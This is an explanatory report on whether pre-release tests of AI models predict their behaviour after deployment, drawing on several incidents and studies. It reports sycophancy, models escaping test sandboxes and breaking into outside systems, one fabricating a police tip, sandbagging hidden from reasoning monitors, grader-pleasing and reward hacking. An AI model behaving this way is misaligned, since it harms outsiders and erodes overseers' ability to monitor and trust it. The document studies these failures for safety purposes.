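Some things that can't be known about a model before release become known afterwards, but mainly to the developer. The developer can see requests from all its customers, while each customer sees only its own, and people harmed by misuse may see none. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish their forecasts of misbehaviour before a release and the measured rates afterwards. If a company did this for several models in a row, customers could judge how far to trust its next forecast, even though they couldn't check the model's safety themselves.

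## How well have tests before release predicted behaviour after it?

Judging a test requires a prediction made before release and a measurement made after it. Developers seldom publish both, so the evidence comes from a few cases, most of which became public because something went wrong.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since the previous May. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

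OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. It generally scored well on fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other people's, and the group seemed to like it. The only warning came from the experts who talk to each new model before launch. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its pre-launch tests did not measure it. It weighed the experts' concerns against the good results and launched the update.

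The A/B test was a poor check because it had much the same weakness as the training. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and reinforcing those that score highly. For this update OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery. It then judged the updated model partly by thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test. A model that had learned to please users was likely to get good ratings from them, and a longer or larger trial would mostly have collected more approval.

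By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even without firm numbers. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some versions early and announce even small updates.

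The new policy gives much more weight to expert testers' unease. The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI did not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserves.

### Forecasts that someone can check

Developers can replay stored conversations through a new model to forecast how often it will behave in certain ways, then check the forecast after launch. Williams and colleagues made that check stricter for GPT-5.4 by registering three hypotheses and fixing their forecasts before they looked at the rates in real use. However, the forecasts included a change that the researchers made to the replay system after GPT-5.4 went on sale, so they were not quite pre-launch forecasts.

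| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Replays forecast misbehaviour better than assuming the previous model's rates will continue | Not supported |
| Replays forecast it better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts | Supported, narrowly, on nine kinds of forbidden content |
| No new kind of misbehaviour appears in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations | A search of real conversations found none |

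The first result is less damning than it looks, because the assumption that nothing will change fails when a new model behaves differently, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

Across three launches, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a method based only on which kinds are common would also produce a high correlation.

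The worst forecast underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. The researchers traced this error to the replay system by running GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and comparing the results with the model's behaviour in the real service. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since fixed the mismatch they suspect was the main cause, so later forecasts should show whether they were right.

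Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. They checked this in hindsight and on one fairly common behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about rarer ones.

Even an accurate forecast would go out of date, because the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time on sale than between one model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions. A developer that measures the rate only in the first week may miss later changes.

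### When the test does the harm

Predicting how a model will behave after release is little help if the model harms outsiders before then. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment. Hard problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks, were central to the incident.

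The breach led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had accessed real outside systems. The test environments belonged to a testing partner, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

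*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review initially missed a fourth incident. Staff found it in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had skipped. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

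In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, which the company said had "minimal real-world impact". Some involved the websites of American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that in one test Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands and finish the calculation. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide. It said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police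 marked the tip as spam.

The time that developers took to notice these events varied enormously.

| Event | When it happened | Time until the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update reached the public | April 2025 | 2 to 3 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system during a test | January 2026 | About 7 months |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model did the same | From April 2026 | Up to about 3 months |
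| Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 72 days |
| An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | September 2026 | 15 minutes |

OpenAI learned of the flattery quickly because millions of people were talking to the model and could see the problem, whereas hardly anyone was reading the test transcripts. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by partners, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards. The 15 minutes in the last row came after OpenAI had extended live monitoring to its training runs.

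Holding back a release would not have prevented any of the harm that arose in testing. Anthropic sold Mythos 5 only to vetted customers, yet it was among the models that entered outsiders' systems. The harm was not limited to the most capable models, since it also involved Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest.

Earlier tests had identified the two tendencies that Anthropic blames for the break-ins, but had not shown that they would lead a model to break into real computers. Anthropic had described both in previous system cards. One is motivated reasoning, in which Claude explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. The other is recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

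Anthropic suspects that flawed training exercises, which a model can pass by cheating, contributed to the problem. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such exercises and ran it in simulations based partly on the year's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated companies. Several models already on sale did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. That is encouraging, but a simulation built after an accident can only show whether a model would repeat something like it.

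### What the developers changed

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and its riskier training exercises. It moved the most dangerous tests to stronger isolation. It also added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to keep test environments offline by default, to check that each exercise can be solved, and to write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of statements that may be false. In October it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI tightened isolation, began monitoring every run in which Astra uses tools, and required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it widely.

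The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reported that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. The Philadelphia police had called the delay in detecting and reporting the fake tip "unacceptable".

These changes make testing safer but probably less informative. An agent without internet access can't mishandle a real form, so its developer may not learn that it would, and customers' agents will meet real forms every day. Explicit limits can also hide problems. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra attacked far fewer outside targets once the instructions ruled out the internet, but many customers won't think to write such an instruction. Developers can find some of the problems these tests miss through realistic simulations and live monitoring of early customers.

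### How much better was Astra?

In OpenAI's tests before release, GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the test. The table gives the share of cases in which each model misbehaved. The first four rows come from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so their rates are far higher than in normal use.

| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
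| Attacked a planted target during a hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, with a rule to ask before risky steps | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a severe flag on replayed company tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

With Astra, Sol's failures disappeared in the two tests that drew on the Hugging Face incident and fell by roughly half to two-thirds in the two tests closest to everyday work. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on exercises built to match the planted-target test, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. If so, Astra's zero on that test shows that some of this training carried over to a new situation, but the British institute's simulations showed that it did not carry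 over to everything. The last two rows are therefore a better guide than the first two to what customers can expect from Astra.

OpenAI gave a similar warning on 9 September, six days after the release, when it expanded the system card's account of its limitations to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It did not estimate how much worse Astra might do in other settings, and probably couldn't have.

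The halving of severe flags is the card's most useful claim because OpenAI can check it against Astra's behaviour in real use inside the company. It has two weaknesses as a forecast. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, so the replays may resemble real work less closely for Astra. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work differs from that of customers.

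The measurement also depends on a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning, and Astra can mislead such monitors. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly every case for Sol but fewer than 11% for Astra. Nothing suggests that Astra hides its failures in ordinary work, but these tests would be a poor way to detect a later model that did.

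### What outside testers get to see

Outside testers could check a developer's predictions independently, if they had enough time and access. Their published terms vary widely.

| Tester | Work | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Astra, before release | 3 days | Written reasoning, with high-volume use on 2 of the days |
| UK AI Security Institute | Astra, before release | Described only as limited | Written reasoning |
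| US government | Models covered by the June executive order | Up to 30 days | Early access, if the developer volunteers |
| METR | Anthropic's four incidents, afterwards | 8 weeks at first | Transcripts, and staff who may share confidential information |

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, got the longest confirmed period and the widest access, but only after the harm had occurred. Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it thinks necessary. Preparing for the inquiry was itself useful, because Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

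In one of OpenAI's own assessments, Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser, and another 12 to adapt it to the official version. A tester with three days, as Apollo had, could run many such attempts at once but would have little time to learn from one batch before starting the next. Apollo also couldn't read Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with an older model's.

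The British institute still found attacks on outside targets, which OpenAI had not found in its planted-target test. It mostly confirmed OpenAI's findings on other questions. For example, when told to follow a rule about how to write its reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, which supports OpenAI's concern that Astra has more control over what monitors can read. The institute ran out of time to test whether monitors could catch Astra during long tasks, which matter most for an agent.

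Insiders sometimes find more jailbreaks because they can see more of the system. OpenAI's own testers, who had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, found new jailbreaks that got help with developing software exploits. OpenAI added defences against them. Four private firms, which could see which safeguard had blocked a request, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The two groups may have counted successes differently, but the results suggest that when outsiders find no severe jailbreaks, this partly reflects what they could see. Amazon's researchers also found a bypass in Fable 5 within days of launch, despite thousands of hours of work by Anthropic and outside testers.

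The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is harder to assess. The public learned of its best-known finding about a closed model, that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, from Anthropic, after the model had gone off sale. Outsiders can judge a conclusion like that only if they know how long the testers had and what they tried.

Outside testers usually have no access to private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Using public conversations, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% by guessing. When the automated grader couldn't read the models' reasoning, as outside testers' graders usually can't, its average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though that difference could be due to chance.

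More outside testing also creates more places where something can go wrong. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in environments built by a partner. In a separate case, the British institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Why the public record misleads

Most faults that testers find before a launch never become public, because the developer fixes them and has little reason to mention them. The failures people hear about are mostly ones that testing missed. In the invented example below, two companies have the same public record.

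| Invented example | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious fault | 20 | 5 |
| Faults found and fixed before release | 15 | 0 |
| Faults that the public sees | 5 | 5 |

Company A's tests catch three-quarters of its faults and company B's catch none, but an outsider can't tell the companies apart by counting their public failures.

The few successes that developers have published suggest that testing achieves more than the list of failures implies. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing that the model was writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, a sign that it was trying to please its graders. In the spring Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training exercises for problems such as cheating or broken tasks, and fixed them before using them again. The most visible success is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1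 Astra.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because failures go uncounted when nobody looks for them. Before its July review, Anthropic knew of no break-ins during its tests, although at least two had already happened. And the successes above come from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish.

Developers could provide better data by publishing forecasts, as Williams and colleagues suggest, provided that they measured the forecast rates the same way before and after each launch and included the launches that went badly. They could also report how many serious faults they found before release, which test found each one, and how many surfaced afterwards.

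Developers could estimate how many faults their testers miss by planting some. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gives its testers ten models with deliberately trained faults, without saying which models they are, and the testers identify eight, or 80%. If the same testers found 12 natural faults over the year, there were probably about 15 in total, and they missed about 3. Anthropic's model trained on 80 flawed exercises shows that developers can produce such faults. The estimate works only if planted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones, and planted faults may well be easier.

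False alarms are the hardest errors to count because customers never use a model that a developer holds back over a worrying test, so nobody learns whether it would have behaved badly. OpenAI could replay its staff's later tasks through GPT-6.1 Astra and compare the flags with GPT-6.2's, which would show whether the gap between the two models was as large as it believed in September. This would still be a simulation, but it would cost little and would test the decision to withhold a finished model from every customer.
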